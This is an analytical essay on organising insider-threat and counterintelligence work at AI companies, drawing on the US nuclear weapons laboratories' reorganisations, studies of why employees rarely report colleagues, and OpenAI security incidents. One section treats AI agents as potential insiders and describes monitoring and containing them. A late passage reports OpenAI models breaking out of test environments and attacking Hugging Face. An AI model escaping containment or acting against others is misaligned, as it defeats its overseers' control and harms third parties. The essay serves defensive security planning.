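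It also helps to make whoever holds the information responsible for sharing it. If personnel has to send the hub every resignation notice, the hub can compare each departure with recent downloads, rather than requesting notices only for people it already suspects. But the hub then collects a great deal of private information about people who have done nothing wrong. The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends limiting who can read this information, deleting sensitive material that turns out to be irrelevant, and having supervisors or outsiders check what the analysts look at.

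A company also needs a rule for disputes. In the example, the research head may want the engineer to keep full access for the last two weeks to finish some work, while the head of security wants to remove it on 15 June. The rule could be that the stricter option applies for 48 hours, within which the chief executive must decide in writing. The delay would do little harm if it affected one engineer, but it could be very expensive if it stopped a training run, so the chief executive would need a deputy who could decide at night or at weekends.

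Secret inquiries need an exception, because removing access may warn the suspect. The head of the hub should be able to leave access in place and watch, as OpenAI did with the recorder it had found. But if the suspect can still reach something as valuable as the weights, the chief executive should also have to agree, or the board committee if the chief executive might be involved.

This rule still leaves most disputes to someone who cares about the release date. The board committee should therefore see a list of every decision in which the chief executive overruled security. A single entry may reflect good judgement about a trivial risk, but if the head of security has lost eleven disputes out of twelve, the directors should ask why the company so rarely follows its security department's advice.

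RAND's list of security measures is compatible with this arrangement but gives little support for the arrangement's details. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats, and the study focused on the theft of weights. A division of work suited to guarding one large file may not protect methods that dozens of people know.

### AI agents with an employee's access

Some of the "users" in a developer's logs are now AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may be able to read code, change files and send messages, much as an engineer can. Pistillo and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue that government agencies should treat such models as potential insiders. They point out that most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, so existing programmes may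 not cover AI models. The 2012 federal policy has such a definition, although the task force's 2024 guide already counts a computer process acting for an individual as a user whose activity an agency can monitor.

The memorandum's proposals adapt measures that governments use for people. An agency would test a model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. It would also write down in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and have a procedure for containing such a model and withdrawing its permissions. The memorandum is about the US government and does not specify which office should do this.

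Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Much of their evidence comes from experiments that put models in artificial situations, and they acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in real use. An agent also has no debts, foreign trips or disciplinary file, so half of the hub's records are useless for understanding it. A company can deal with an engineer who steals files, but if an agent steals them because of a flaw in its model, every other agent running on that model may have the same flaw, and removing one agent's access would achieve little.

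Even so, the hub should receive the agents' logs. An engineer who wants to avoid a download alarm could tell an agent to collect the files a few at a time. Separate teams watching agents and people could both miss this, because the agent would be following instructions and the engineer would have opened nothing unusual. The logs should therefore connect each agent to the person who started it and to a manager who approved its access.

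The hub's analysts would struggle to explain why a model misbehaved when nobody had told it to. Researchers are better at answering technical questions about a model's training and instructions, but those who trained the model may want to believe that the incident was a harmless mistake. A technical team from outside the model's project should therefore make the diagnosis, and the hub should keep the case open until that team reports. The company can be much quicker to suspend an agent than an employee, since a false alarm wastes some computing time and delays a task but doesn't damage anybody's career.

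## What the US nuclear weapons laboratories tried, and what carries over

Since the 1980s, the US Department of Energy has moved its counterintelligence staff four times, often after a scandal or a harsh review. This history comes close to a trial of several arrangements within one scientific institution, which would make it easier to decide where counterintelligence belongs.

Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977 by merging about 40 government organisations, mainly to deal with an energy crisis. Much of its work depends on open research, but it also inherited the weapons programme, which depends on secrecy. The table follows *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* (2009), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

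| Period | Where counterintelligence sat | Whom its head answered to |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Inside the Office of Security | Head of that office |
| 1990s, until 1998 | Inside the Office of Intelligence | Head of that office |
| 1998–99 | An independent Office of Counterintelligence | Energy secretary |
| 1999–2006 | Two offices, one in the department and one in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Energy secretary for one, NNSA administrator for the other |
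| Since 2006 | One part of a joint Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence | Director of the joint office, who answers to the energy secretary |

### A small staff in somebody else's office

In 1999 President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the laboratories. Its panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. The chapter *Management and Planning* in the panel's report covers the years before 1998.

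In the 1980s counterintelligence belonged to the Department of Energy's Office of Security, whose main job was to protect buildings. After a 1983 report on the threat from terrorists, the department roughly doubled its security budget over five years and bought helicopters, fortified guard towers and vehicle barriers, but counterintelligence remained tiny. The FBI lent the department an agent in 1988 to help build a programme, but managers gave the agent no support and no access to senior officials.

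The Oak Ridge site had more than three weapons for each of its armed security officers, but a spy had easier ways into the weapons laboratories than attacking the fence. Between mid-1988 and the mid-1990s, the number of foreign visitors to the main laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 a year, and the number from countries the government considered sensitive more than tripled. The panel thought a foreign agent could probably get an access pass, walk in and start a conversation.

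By the 1990s the staff had moved to the Office of Intelligence, whose main job was to assess other countries' weapons programmes. Their new colleagues knew more about foreign governments, but counterintelligence was still a minor part of the office's work. In 1994 the FBI withdrew two agents on loan, who had complained about their limited access. In the 1997 financial year the department budgeted $3.7 million for counterintelligence but spent only $2.3 million. The panel asked senior officials whom they answered to, and the reply was always that it depended.

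These years are decent evidence against putting counterintelligence under a manager with a bigger, more visible job. An AI company that gives the work to its CISO would run a similar risk, because outside hackers attack every day and the CISO may go years without seeing a spy. But the department's programme was so short of money that it might have failed under any manager, and a larger budget might have helped more than moving it.

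### The Wen Ho Lee inquiry

The best-known case began while counterintelligence was part of the Energy Department's intelligence office. In 1995 an American agency obtained a classified Chinese document that described seven US nuclear warheads. The intelligence office opened an administrative inquiry with limited help from the FBI, which later ran a full investigation.

PFIAB's *Assessments*, another chapter of the Rudman report, describes how narrow the search was. Investigators pursued only one of the seven warheads, the W-88, and considered only bomb designers at the laboratories and only a four-year period. Yet many government and military bodies had held key details of the W-88 since at least 1983, and any of them could have been the source.

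Suppose, with invented numbers, there was a 70% chance that the leak came from a bomb designer and an independent 70% chance that it happened within those four years. The chance that both guesses were right would be only 49%, so investigators could have studied every suspect on their list carefully and still been slightly more likely than not to miss the source. And nobody was looking for whoever had leaked details of the other six warheads.

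The suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. He lost his job in March 1999 after allegedly failing a polygraph test. Officials also accused him of not reporting contacts with Chinese officials. He later pleaded guilty to one charge of unlawfully keeping national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58 charges. The judge criticised the government's conduct. The plea did not establish how the W-88 details had got out.

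There was also a real security failure, which inspectors had warned about in 1986. They said users at one weapons laboratory could move classified files to an open part of the computer system without detection. Another warning appears in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000), by a team advised by Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence head. In 1994 the Energy Department's own oversight office found that nothing prevented such transfers at Los Alamos, and told the responsible officials and Congress. Nobody fixed the problem, and in April 1999 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, confirmed that someone at Los Alamos had transferred classified weapons codes to an unclassified system.

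The two failures need different remedies. Making a named person responsible for each reported weakness might have dealt with the computer problem, but it would not have helped the W-88 inquiry. There, someone needed to ask who else had held the information, and since when, before anyone settled on a suspect. A separate department can neglect that question as easily as a line manager can.

Rudman's panel also found no regular process for deciding whether a suspect should keep their access while investigators gathered evidence. The officials who decided were often either absorbed in the details of the case or ignorant of them. Sometimes a person under FBI investigation received a new or renewed security clearance.

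### A direct line to the secretary

In February 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61), which gave the Department of Energy its first independent counterintelligence office. Edward Curran, a senior FBI official, ran the office and reported to the energy secretary. The office soon gained control of counterintelligence funding and staffing at the laboratories, and senior counterintelligence staff at each laboratory gained direct access to the laboratory's director. This formal structure was close to what supporters of a separate security function want.

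Officials had asked for a presidential order because they expected the department's staff to ignore the secretary. Even so, the detailed plan took more than a year to reach the laboratories, arriving on 4 March 1999. Curran had finished his initial study the day after one secretary resigned, and the next did not take office until August 1998. Some officials refused to help and said the reform would not work. In June 1999, after a weeks-long shutdown of the weapons laboratories' computers, Rudman's panel found that an employee could still copy nuclear secrets to a tape and walk out with it.

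Redmond's team visited headquarters and the three main weapons laboratories and found that the reform had made a good but inconsistent start. Curran had the secretary's support and was hiring capable investigators. He also had a dozen retired FBI, CIA and military intelligence officers to inspect the laboratories' programmes, which the team considered the most useful part of the reform. But training in how to recognise espionage had "failed dismally". Scientists also resented the polygraph programme. Its rules kept changing, and headquarters had barely consulted laboratory managers about it.

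Making counterintelligence independent had also created a problem by separating it from security. Within each laboratory, cooperation between the two depended on personal relationships, and Redmond's team pointed out that one retirement or transfer could break a link. Warning signs could then stay scattered, as they had with Aldrich Ames. Two of the department's regional offices also refused to share relevant information from personnel files, and did not even tell counterintelligence staff when an employee lost a clearance.

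Curran wanted federal officials to head counterintelligence at each laboratory, because the laboratories had a history of ignoring headquarters. The laboratories argued that scientists would more readily accept a laboratory employee, and he gave way. Nobody tested whether they were right. An AI company faces a similar choice between sending an investigator from the central department to sit with a research group and training an engineer whom the group already trusts.

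The team also found that the department called a measure "implemented" once it had issued the instruction. In September 1999, for example, the department claimed to have implemented a recommendation that counterintelligence staff contact every employee who had met foreigners from sensitive countries. The laboratories' staff knew about the recommendation but had not yet carried it out.

### Two counterintelligence offices

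By then Congress was already changing the structure again. PFIAB (1999) had concluded that the department could not reform itself and suggested moving the weapons programme into a semi-autonomous agency. The panel also warned that reorganisation would almost certainly not be enough, because security depended mostly on the attitudes of laboratory staff. In October 1999 Congress created the agency, the NNSA, over the administration's objections, and gave it its own counterintelligence office alongside the department's.

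The department's office now wrote counterintelligence policy for all sites but applied it only at those outside the weapons programme. The NNSA's office applied the same policy at the weapons laboratories. The two offices shared some analysts and investigators but reported to different people.

The Hamre commission wanted line managers to be responsible for security, but it thought counterintelligence needed a single chief for the whole department, reporting to the secretary's office. It argued that spies look for attractive targets everywhere and that visiting scientists often travelled between the two kinds of site. So even the best-known advocates of line ownership wanted a central body to investigate spying, and their position was closer to a divided arrangement than their slogan about line managers suggests.

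In 2003 the National Counterintelligence Executive, the office that coordinated American counterintelligence, reviewed the two-office structure. Its reviewers found that laboratories received duplicate and sometimes contradictory instructions, that sensitive information about investigations went to the wrong place, and that the offices did not coordinate what they told the FBI. The directors of the CIA and the FBI endorsed the findings. A law-enforcement officer told the reviewers that the arrangement "might some day" cause the department to miss a serious breach, but the Congressional Research Service's account of the review mentions no spy who escaped because of the confusion. The 2006 edition of its *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* adds that the reviewers also found progress, including cooperation on planning and on joint information-sharing systems.

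Defenders of the two offices blamed managers who would not cooperate. They said the NNSA's office gave the weapons laboratories the sustained attention Congress had demanded, and that the department divided other programmes the same way without trouble. When the department accused NNSA officials of making their own policy, the officials replied that the department's policies were so inadequate that they had no choice.

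This defence is only partly convincing. Good managers could have made the two offices work, but when one office writes the rules and a rival office applies them, the managers have to be unusually good. The defenders were right that a merger would not produce better managers. Congress approved the merger in 2006 but seems to have partly agreed with them, since it said that the department had never "fully and faithfully" implemented the 1999 structure and that more resourceful management could have solved the problems.

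### Back with intelligence

In 2006 the department merged its intelligence and counterintelligence offices, and Congress allowed the new office to absorb the NNSA's counterintelligence staff. The counterintelligence chief became a deputy to the new office's director. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that this deputy no longer controlled counterintelligence money and staff, and apparently needed the director's permission to see the secretary. Members of Congress pointed out that the department had organised the work in much the same way during its earlier troubles, so they arranged for the NNSA's office to return in 2010 unless Congress decided otherwise.

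Supporters of the merger answered that the secretary could now hold one person responsible. They also thought that intelligence about what foreign governments wanted would help counterintelligence officers protect the most likely targets. They cited a rise in investigations as evidence of success, but the rise might reflect better detection, more spying or a lower threshold for opening a case.

Some counterintelligence officers at the laboratories said that the six largest sites had each lost 10% of their counterintelligence budgets while headquarters spent more. Headquarters denied this. One officer said that headquarters business had grown from 10% of his time to most of it. Another critic claimed that the NNSA had relied on friendly briefings and help from staff, whereas the department used "dragnet tactics" that treated people as guilty. Supporters replied that both offices had followed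 the same procedures. Nearly all these people were unnamed officials whose jobs the merger affected, so it is hard to know how much weight to give either side.

They did agree that a single chain of command was better than two. In 2009 the Senate Armed Services Committee called the merger effective, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024) describes the joint office as still in place, with a director who answers to the secretary. The joint office has lasted far longer than the arrangements of 1998 and 1999, perhaps because it works better or perhaps because people were tired of reorganising.

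### Splitting the insider-threat programme

In 2014 the department set up the insider-threat programme that federal rules required, and again divided it between two offices. The senior official in charge of the programme worked in the security office. The programme's hub, the Analysis and Referral Center, belonged to the counterintelligence office, which supplied its staff, money and rooms and had its own reporting line to the secretary.

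The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Security* (2023) that the department still fell short of seven of the 26 federal minimum standards more than eight years after the start. For instance, it did not require annual training and could not confirm who had completed the training it offered. It also did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it could not tell how many it was failing to monitor.

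The split explains part of this. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023), the senior official lacked the clearance to enter the intelligence office's rooms. The hub did not tell him about all the cases it passed on for action, even though he was supposed to oversee them. An official on the intelligence side said he could have had a classified account for messages about these cases but had never asked for one. The defenders of the two offices in 2003 would have recognised this combination of a bad structure that made the job difficult and an official who did not use the means he had.

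The counterintelligence officers withheld information to protect investigations, but the senior official then could not judge whether the programme worked. The senior official also did not argue for the roughly $55 million over five years that the hub said it needed for monitoring equipment and analysts, because the hub's budget belonged to the other office.

The hub also received patchy information from the laboratories. Private contractors run them, and each has a local group that is supposed to send insider-threat information to the hub. The hub's director said that contractors held information back partly because they feared losing their contracts. One local group told GAO that it reported nothing directly to the hub.

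Outside reviewers gave the department about 50 findings and recommendations. In 2022 the director of national intelligence recommended making the programme a stand-alone body. NASA, which the department had hired as a reviewer, found in 2021 that 16 of the 18 risks it had identified six years earlier remained unresolved. Programme officials had told NASA that they did not need more documentation, and that it might lead to more accountability. In February 2023 the secretary decided to keep the senior official in the security office, but at a higher rank.

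A new departmental order in December 2024 went further by placing the hub inside the programme and making it report to the senior official. GAO's follow-up lists five of its seven recommendations as closed. The other two were still open as of May 2026, although the department had partly addressed both. One is to set up a way to track what the department does about outside reviewers' findings. The other is for the senior official to work out what staff, money and technology the programme needs and advise the secretary.

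GAO closed most of the five recommendations because the new order contained the right instructions. Checking the order is a reasonable way to test whether the department has accepted a recommendation, but it relies on nearly the same meaning of "implemented" that Redmond's team objected to in 2000. An order can require the hub to report to the senior official without ensuring that the hub tells that official about a difficult case. Closing a recommendation also doesn't mean that the department has met all seven standards it had been missing, though it has resumed the annual reports that one of them requires.

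### Why the sequence does not settle the question

Rudman's panel compared the Energy Department with organisations such as NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which it said had done good science with a respectable security record. It called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort", but those organisations had different secrets, employees and enemies, so the comparison does not show that the Energy Department's structure caused its failures.

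Comparing the department before and after its reforms is not much better, because the reforms overlapped. The laboratories received the plan for the independent office in March 1999, and Congress had created a second office by October. Around the same time, the department introduced polygraphs, suspended visits by foreign scientists, shut down computers and appointed a security czar. If the laboratories were safer in 2000 than in 1998, any of these changes could have been responsible.

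Nobody knows how many spies there were at the laboratories in any of these periods either. Rudman's panel found hard evidence of only sporadic penetrations by foreign services but called the possible damage incalculable. Reviewers therefore judged each arrangement by whether messages arrived, officials had access and staff received training. Like the federal standards for insider-threat programmes, these checks cover how an office operates rather than its results.

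The timing of the reviews introduces another bias. Presidents and congressional committees usually order an inquiry after something has gone wrong, so an arrangement that happened to be in place during a scandal will look worse than one that was in place when nobody was checking.

The record better supports the narrower conclusion that each reorganisation removed one boundary but created or exposed another, where information then got stuck. Making counterintelligence independent in 1998 weakened its connection with security. Creating the NNSA divided counterintelligence itself, and after the 2006 merger the complaints were about the distance between headquarters and the laboratories. An AI company should expect the same problem whichever arrangement it chooses. Before moving a team, it could list what the team learns from neighbouring teams and decide how that information will reach it after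 the move.

### Where AI companies resemble the laboratories

AI researchers, like weapons scientists, train in universities where people advance by sharing results. Rudman's panel found that laboratory staff were hostile to security, and a few lectures will not remove that attitude at the laboratories or at AI companies. Energy Department headquarters made the hostility worse by announcing polygraphs without persuading anyone that they were useful. An AI company that wants to restrict access to a training method would do better to have a senior researcher explain the threat first, and to settle the rules before announcing them.

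The weapons laboratories and AI developers both depend on foreign talent. Immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe were central to the first atomic bomb, and so was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. By 1995, noncitizens earned 40% of American doctorates in science and engineering. A rule that treated foreign birth as a warning sign would put a large part of a research staff under suspicion while missing American-born spies such as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames. It would also discourage innocent people from reporting an approach by a foreign official. A company can ask all staff to report such approaches and base its inquiries on what people can access and how they behave.

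The Rudman report describes laboratory scientists who resented rules made by administrators who did not understand the work. The administrators often had no good reply, because they could not tell which rules really obstructed the research. AI companies have a similar problem, and it may be worse there, since a star researcher who dislikes an inquiry can move to a competitor, and the research head knows it. Someone who understands the research but does not depend on that researcher should help judge whether a complaint about a rule is fair.

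### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI company cannot grant security clearances, which involve background checks and periodic reinvestigations, so it has to rely on its own hiring checks and on what it observes afterwards. The laboratories' experience suggests that lacking clearances matters less than it seems. In the late 1980s the backlog of personnel investigations exceeded 120,000. Inspectors later found that one laboratory had given clearances for nuclear secrets to more than 2,000 employees who did not need access to classified information, and that some people had received clearances to shorten the walk from their cars. An AI company can avoid that mistake by removing unused access.

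The legal powers also differ. The government could convict Lee for keeping defence information without proving he had passed it to anyone. Model weights are not normally classified, so a company depends mainly on trade-secret law, computer-crime law and its employment contracts. It also cannot copy the polygraph programme, because federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors for routine screening. But a company can usually take someone off a project or dismiss them faster than a government body can revoke a clearance.

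AI companies have almost the opposite turnover pattern from the laboratories. Many weapons scientists stay for decades, while the department had eleven secretaries in roughly its first 30 years. Rudman's panel correctly expected officials to outlast Richardson's interest in reform. At an AI company, the chief executive may stay while researchers leave for rivals after a year or two. Reforms should therefore be quicker to carry out, but departing researchers legally take more of the company's secrets with them in their heads. The hub also has less time to learn each person's normal behaviour.

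Share ownership gives AI employees a direct interest in both preventing a theft and keeping quiet about one. To take invented numbers, an engineer who owns $2 million of company shares would lose $100,000 if news of a stolen model cut their value by 5%. The incentive to keep quiet is particularly strong when employees are about to sell shares. Laboratory scientists do not own shares in their laboratories, but the contractors who withheld information to protect their contracts had a similar motive. A company could make reporting safer by promising that nobody will lose pay or shares for promptly reporting an incident.

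Release deadlines make it harder for an AI company to stop work. Richardson could shut down the weapons laboratories' computers for weeks without losing customers to a rival, whereas an AI company that did the same might lose its lead. Stopping is still possible, as Anthropic showed in 2026 when its product teams put most new features on hold. But a control that requires a long shutdown will meet more resistance at a company, so its security department should look first for changes it can make one project at a time.

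The laboratories were also under much closer outside scrutiny. Their failures are public because inspectors and congressional auditors could read the files, question staff and publish what they found. No comparable body routinely does this for AI developers, so a company could fail to meet basic standards for years without anyone outside noticing.

AI companies and the laboratories both need the FBI for searches and arrests, but the laboratories had far more of its attention. FBI executives ran the Energy Department's counterintelligence office after 1998, and by 2009 the bureau had 16 agents working at 12 of the department's sites. An AI company has to persuade the FBI to take a case. The Congressional Research Service thought that putting the bureau in charge at the laboratories might make scientists less willing to cooperate, and many AI researchers might react the same way. A company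 could agree in advance with its local FBI office on whom to call and what evidence to preserve. It should also make sure any agent who comes to help can speak to senior managers, because the lack of such access frustrated the agents who went to the Energy Department in 1988 and 1994.

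## Whom employees will report to

Investigators depend heavily on what other employees tell them. Logs can record an engineer downloading 400 files, but not photographing a screen or talking about a second job. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents to human behaviour, such as delay in reporting a colleague, rather than to weak technology. The security team's place in the company therefore matters partly because it affects which employees will report concerns.

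Employees face different risks when they report a security weakness than when they report a colleague. An engineer who says that the alarm for unauthorised copying doesn't cover the backup server accuses nobody of disloyalty, but annoys whoever has to fix it, who may be the engineer's own manager. An engineer who says that a teammate has been photographing screens may wreck an innocent person's career, and may still have to sit next to that person the following week. It would be reasonable for the engineer to report the server problem to somebody outside the team, and the concern about the teammate to somebody familiar.

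### Why people keep quiet about colleagues

The best evidence comes from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security. Federal rules told people with security clearances to report colleagues' troubling behaviour in 13 areas, including foreign influence, money and alcohol, but very few did. To find out why, Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 agencies for *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003). They also ran six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 coworkers at two military bases and an intelligence agency. Local security contacts invited the participants, who may therefore have been friendlier to security than most staff.

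Both groups accepted the duty to report and said they would report an obvious security violation or a threat of violence. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble or mental illness, because they couldn't see what these had to do with espionage. One supervisor guessed that for every such case reported, a hundred went unreported. Coworkers also complained that nobody told them what happened after a report. For all they knew, the supervisor might do nothing, or security might respond so harshly that the person lost their job.

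Supervisors also kept quiet because they lost control of a case once security had it. Personnel departments could choose a milder or harsher penalty, but security could only let people keep their clearance or revoke it, and without a clearance they couldn't work. Many supervisors therefore preferred to counsel a heavy drinker themselves. An AI company has no clearances to revoke, so its staff may fear the security department less, although a researcher who loses access to the code can't do much work either.

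Wood and Marshall-Mies summarise older studies that measured how little supervisors and coworkers disclose. In 864 cases where the government revoked a clearance, supervisors supplied 13% of the damaging information about military personnel but only 4% or 5% of it about civilians and contractors, who are closer to an AI company's staff. Coworkers supplied about 1% at most. In a separate study of 4,721 routine reviews, supervisors gave relevant information in 2% to 5% of the cases where investigators interviewed them, coworkers in 1% to 3%, and ex-spouses in 16% to 29%. Most of the people under review presumably had nothing to hide, and investigators interviewed very few ex-spouses, so the lower figure for coworkers doesn't prove that they were covering up.

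Employees are more likely to report wrongdoing when it is serious. In a 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees, 35% of those who had seen somebody use an official position for personal benefit reported it, compared with 78% of those who had seen a bribe or kickback. The 78% figure is uncertain because only 23 people had seen a bribe. Across all the kinds of fraud, waste and abuse in the survey, two-fifths of those who reported said they then suffered retaliation or were threatened with it.

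People can also explain away conduct that is plainly against the rules. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, who spied with John Walker in the Navy, saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission and knew he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work. Jonathan Pollard's supervisor had caught him lying and noticed how many secret documents he was requesting, but treated him as a bad employee to get rid of. The supervisor suspected a security problem only when a coworker reported seeing Pollard carry a package of top-secret material to a car late on a Friday.

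Theodore Sarbin, whose literature review fed into the PERSEREC study, thought it unreasonable to expect much reporting, because people learn from childhood that informing on their peers is wrong. Wood and Marshall-Mies were more hopeful, and proposed that everybody be required to report a short list of serious behaviours, while lesser problems would go to programmes that help employees. They also wanted security staff to keep the reporter's name confidential, acknowledge each report and, where appropriate, share the outcome.

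PERSEREC later drew up such a list, and ODNI's *Personnel Security* page describes the behaviours on it as serious and says they "require little or no speculation". At an AI company, the list might include uploading code to a personal account or hiding contact with a foreign official. A short list leaves out weaker clues, so a company should choose carefully which behaviours to include. Aldrich Ames's managers, for example, saw both his drinking and his unexplained wealth, and the wealth was the better clue to include.

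It is still uncertain whether any of this produces more reports. In 2019, experts interviewed by PERSEREC again recommended clearer rules and training built on realistic scenarios, and some thought people faced too few consequences for staying silent. *The pull to do nothing would be strong* (Holden, Munro and colleagues, 2025) describes the research on coworker reporting as sparse and unconvincing, with little evidence on how much employees use reporting schemes or how much the schemes help.

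### Warnings that managers do not pass on

A colleague who tells a manager may feel that the duty is done, but the manager still has to tell security. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) tested how often serious information held elsewhere in the Defense Department reaches security. They took five sets of department records, covering events such as sexual assault allegations, criminal investigations and positive drug tests, and checked whether each event had a matching report in the department's security system, allowing a gap of one, two or six months.

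Between 65% and 99% of the events had no matching report, depending on the type of event and the gap allowed. Criminal investigations had the lowest share of missing reports, at 66% to 73%, apart from the most generous count for one group of drug-related discharges. The share for positive drug tests was 91% to 98%. Somebody in the department already knew about every event, so coworkers' dislike of informing can't be the whole explanation. The figures don't show where the information stopped. A commander may have kept it from the security manager, or the security manager may never have entered it, and a report filed under an unrelated heading would have counted as missing. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommend sending such records to the security system automatically, which removes the chance to withhold them.

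In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected cases that show why a manager might fail to act on a warning. The worst case is that of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors. Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, and the Army needed psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Hasan was also about to transfer from Walter Reed, the Army hospital where he worked, so his superiors could get rid of the problem by doing nothing.

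Their silence then misled investigators. Hasan's formal evaluations were all positive despite his very poor work. When a counterterrorism task force examined his emails to a suspected terrorist, it relied on those evaluations and interviewed nobody who knew him. A research head who writes a glowing reference to move a difficult engineer to another team could mislead the company's investigators in the same way.

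Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, and Yemeni authorities later arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." The plants' rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but his coworkers apparently didn't report him. Those who heard the remark may have taken it for a joke. Bunn and Sagan don't claim that he harmed any of the plants.

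They also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or coworker before they attacked. The figure suggests that somebody usually notices a warning sign but, as with Ames's drinking, a great many harmless employees probably worry their colleagues in similar ways.

### Comparing the two routes

Managers hear more than security staff do. *Supervisors as a Security Sensor*, which outlines a training tool from the American research organisation MITRE, notes that supervisors see behaviour that security departments have struggled to learn about. But this helps security only if managers pass on enough of what they hear.

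Security can receive more reports when employees report to it directly, even if they are less willing to do so than to tell their manager. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees make 100 worrying observations about colleagues in a year. If they can report only to their manager, they mention 40, and the manager forwards a quarter, so 10 reach security. If they can report only to security, they mention 20 because they don't know anybody there, but all 20 reach security.

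Reporting through managers delivers more reports than direct reporting only if the rate of reporting to managers, multiplied by the share of reports they forward, is higher than the direct reporting rate. With rates of 40% for reporting to managers and 20% for reporting directly, managers would have to forward more than half of what they hear.

A company could also let employees report to either their manager or the security team. It gains less from this if the people who would go to security would have told their manager anyway.

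| Route | Told to a manager | Forwarded by the manager | Told to security directly | Total reaching security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager only | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Security only | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Both, with 20 people switching from the manager to security | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Both, with different people using each | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Each extra layer of management reduces the number of reports that reach security. If a team lead tells a research head, who tells security, and both managers forward half of what they hear, only 10 of the 40 reports arrive. Both would have to forward about 71% to match the 20 that arrive by the direct route.

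No study has measured these three rates at an AI company. The closest figure for forwarding is from Dickerhoof and colleagues, who found a matching report for at most 35% of known events. At that rate, 14 reports in the example would get through by way of the manager, still fewer than 20. The comparison is loose because their events came from military and police records, and a company team lead may behave quite differently from an Army commander.

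Reporting to managers might still be worthwhile if they filter well. Suppose that 5 of the 100 observations concern real thieves, and that these are as likely to be reported as the rest. The manager then hears about two of the thieves, on average, while security would hear about only one directly. A manager who recognised both could send security 10 reports containing two thieves, which is much better than the 20 reports containing one that security would receive directly. So the company should apply the condition to serious cases separately. More serious cases can reach security through managers than directly, even if managers forward fewer reports overall, but only if managers can tell which cases are serious, and the managers of Ames and Hasan could not or did not.

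A rule that managers must forward anything on the short list, and may use their judgement about the rest, should put off fewer people than a rule that they must forward everything. Some employees confide in a manager because the manager will deal with the matter quietly. If a rule to forward everything cut the number who speak to their manager from 40 to 15, security would receive 15 reports, fewer than by the direct route, and managers would lose the chance to help the other 25 people.

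The rate of direct reporting can also change. Coworkers in the PERSEREC focus groups disagreed about whom they would tell, usually depending on whom they knew. One said security was the last place they would go because they didn't want to report somebody's problem to a stranger. Another had friends in security and would bypass the supervisor. Some saw their supervisor once a year, and some had never realised there was a security manager. One participant suggested that security staff should go round and talk to people. A company that wants more direct reports could try this at little cost and measure the result by recording which route each report took.

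### Warnings about weaknesses at OpenAI

OpenAI's record suggests a different problem with reporting weaknesses. According to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, some employees began raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff went to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

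In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After an outsider broke in that year and took details about GPT-4, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the intruder saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, but employees told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

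OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. In June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had received a formal warning for taking the memo to the board, and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. The company accused him of leaking. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

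The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employer may punish a breach of confidentiality more harshly when the employee has already annoyed its leaders. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the personnel file. Whoever was right, his former colleagues could see that a man who had warned the board lost his job within months, and some may have decided to keep quiet.

Other employees spoke up anyway. The release schedule took priority over the two employees' request for closer monitoring of model tests, and they told Frenkel and colleagues that no extra protections followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented this, but the employees had clearly identified a weakness. Two employees also said that the company dismissed or acted too slowly on months of questions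 about testing and the software it used for everyday safety.

In July 2026, the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's CISO, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. An employee who saw his first message might reasonably have wondered how he would respond to a warning from staff.

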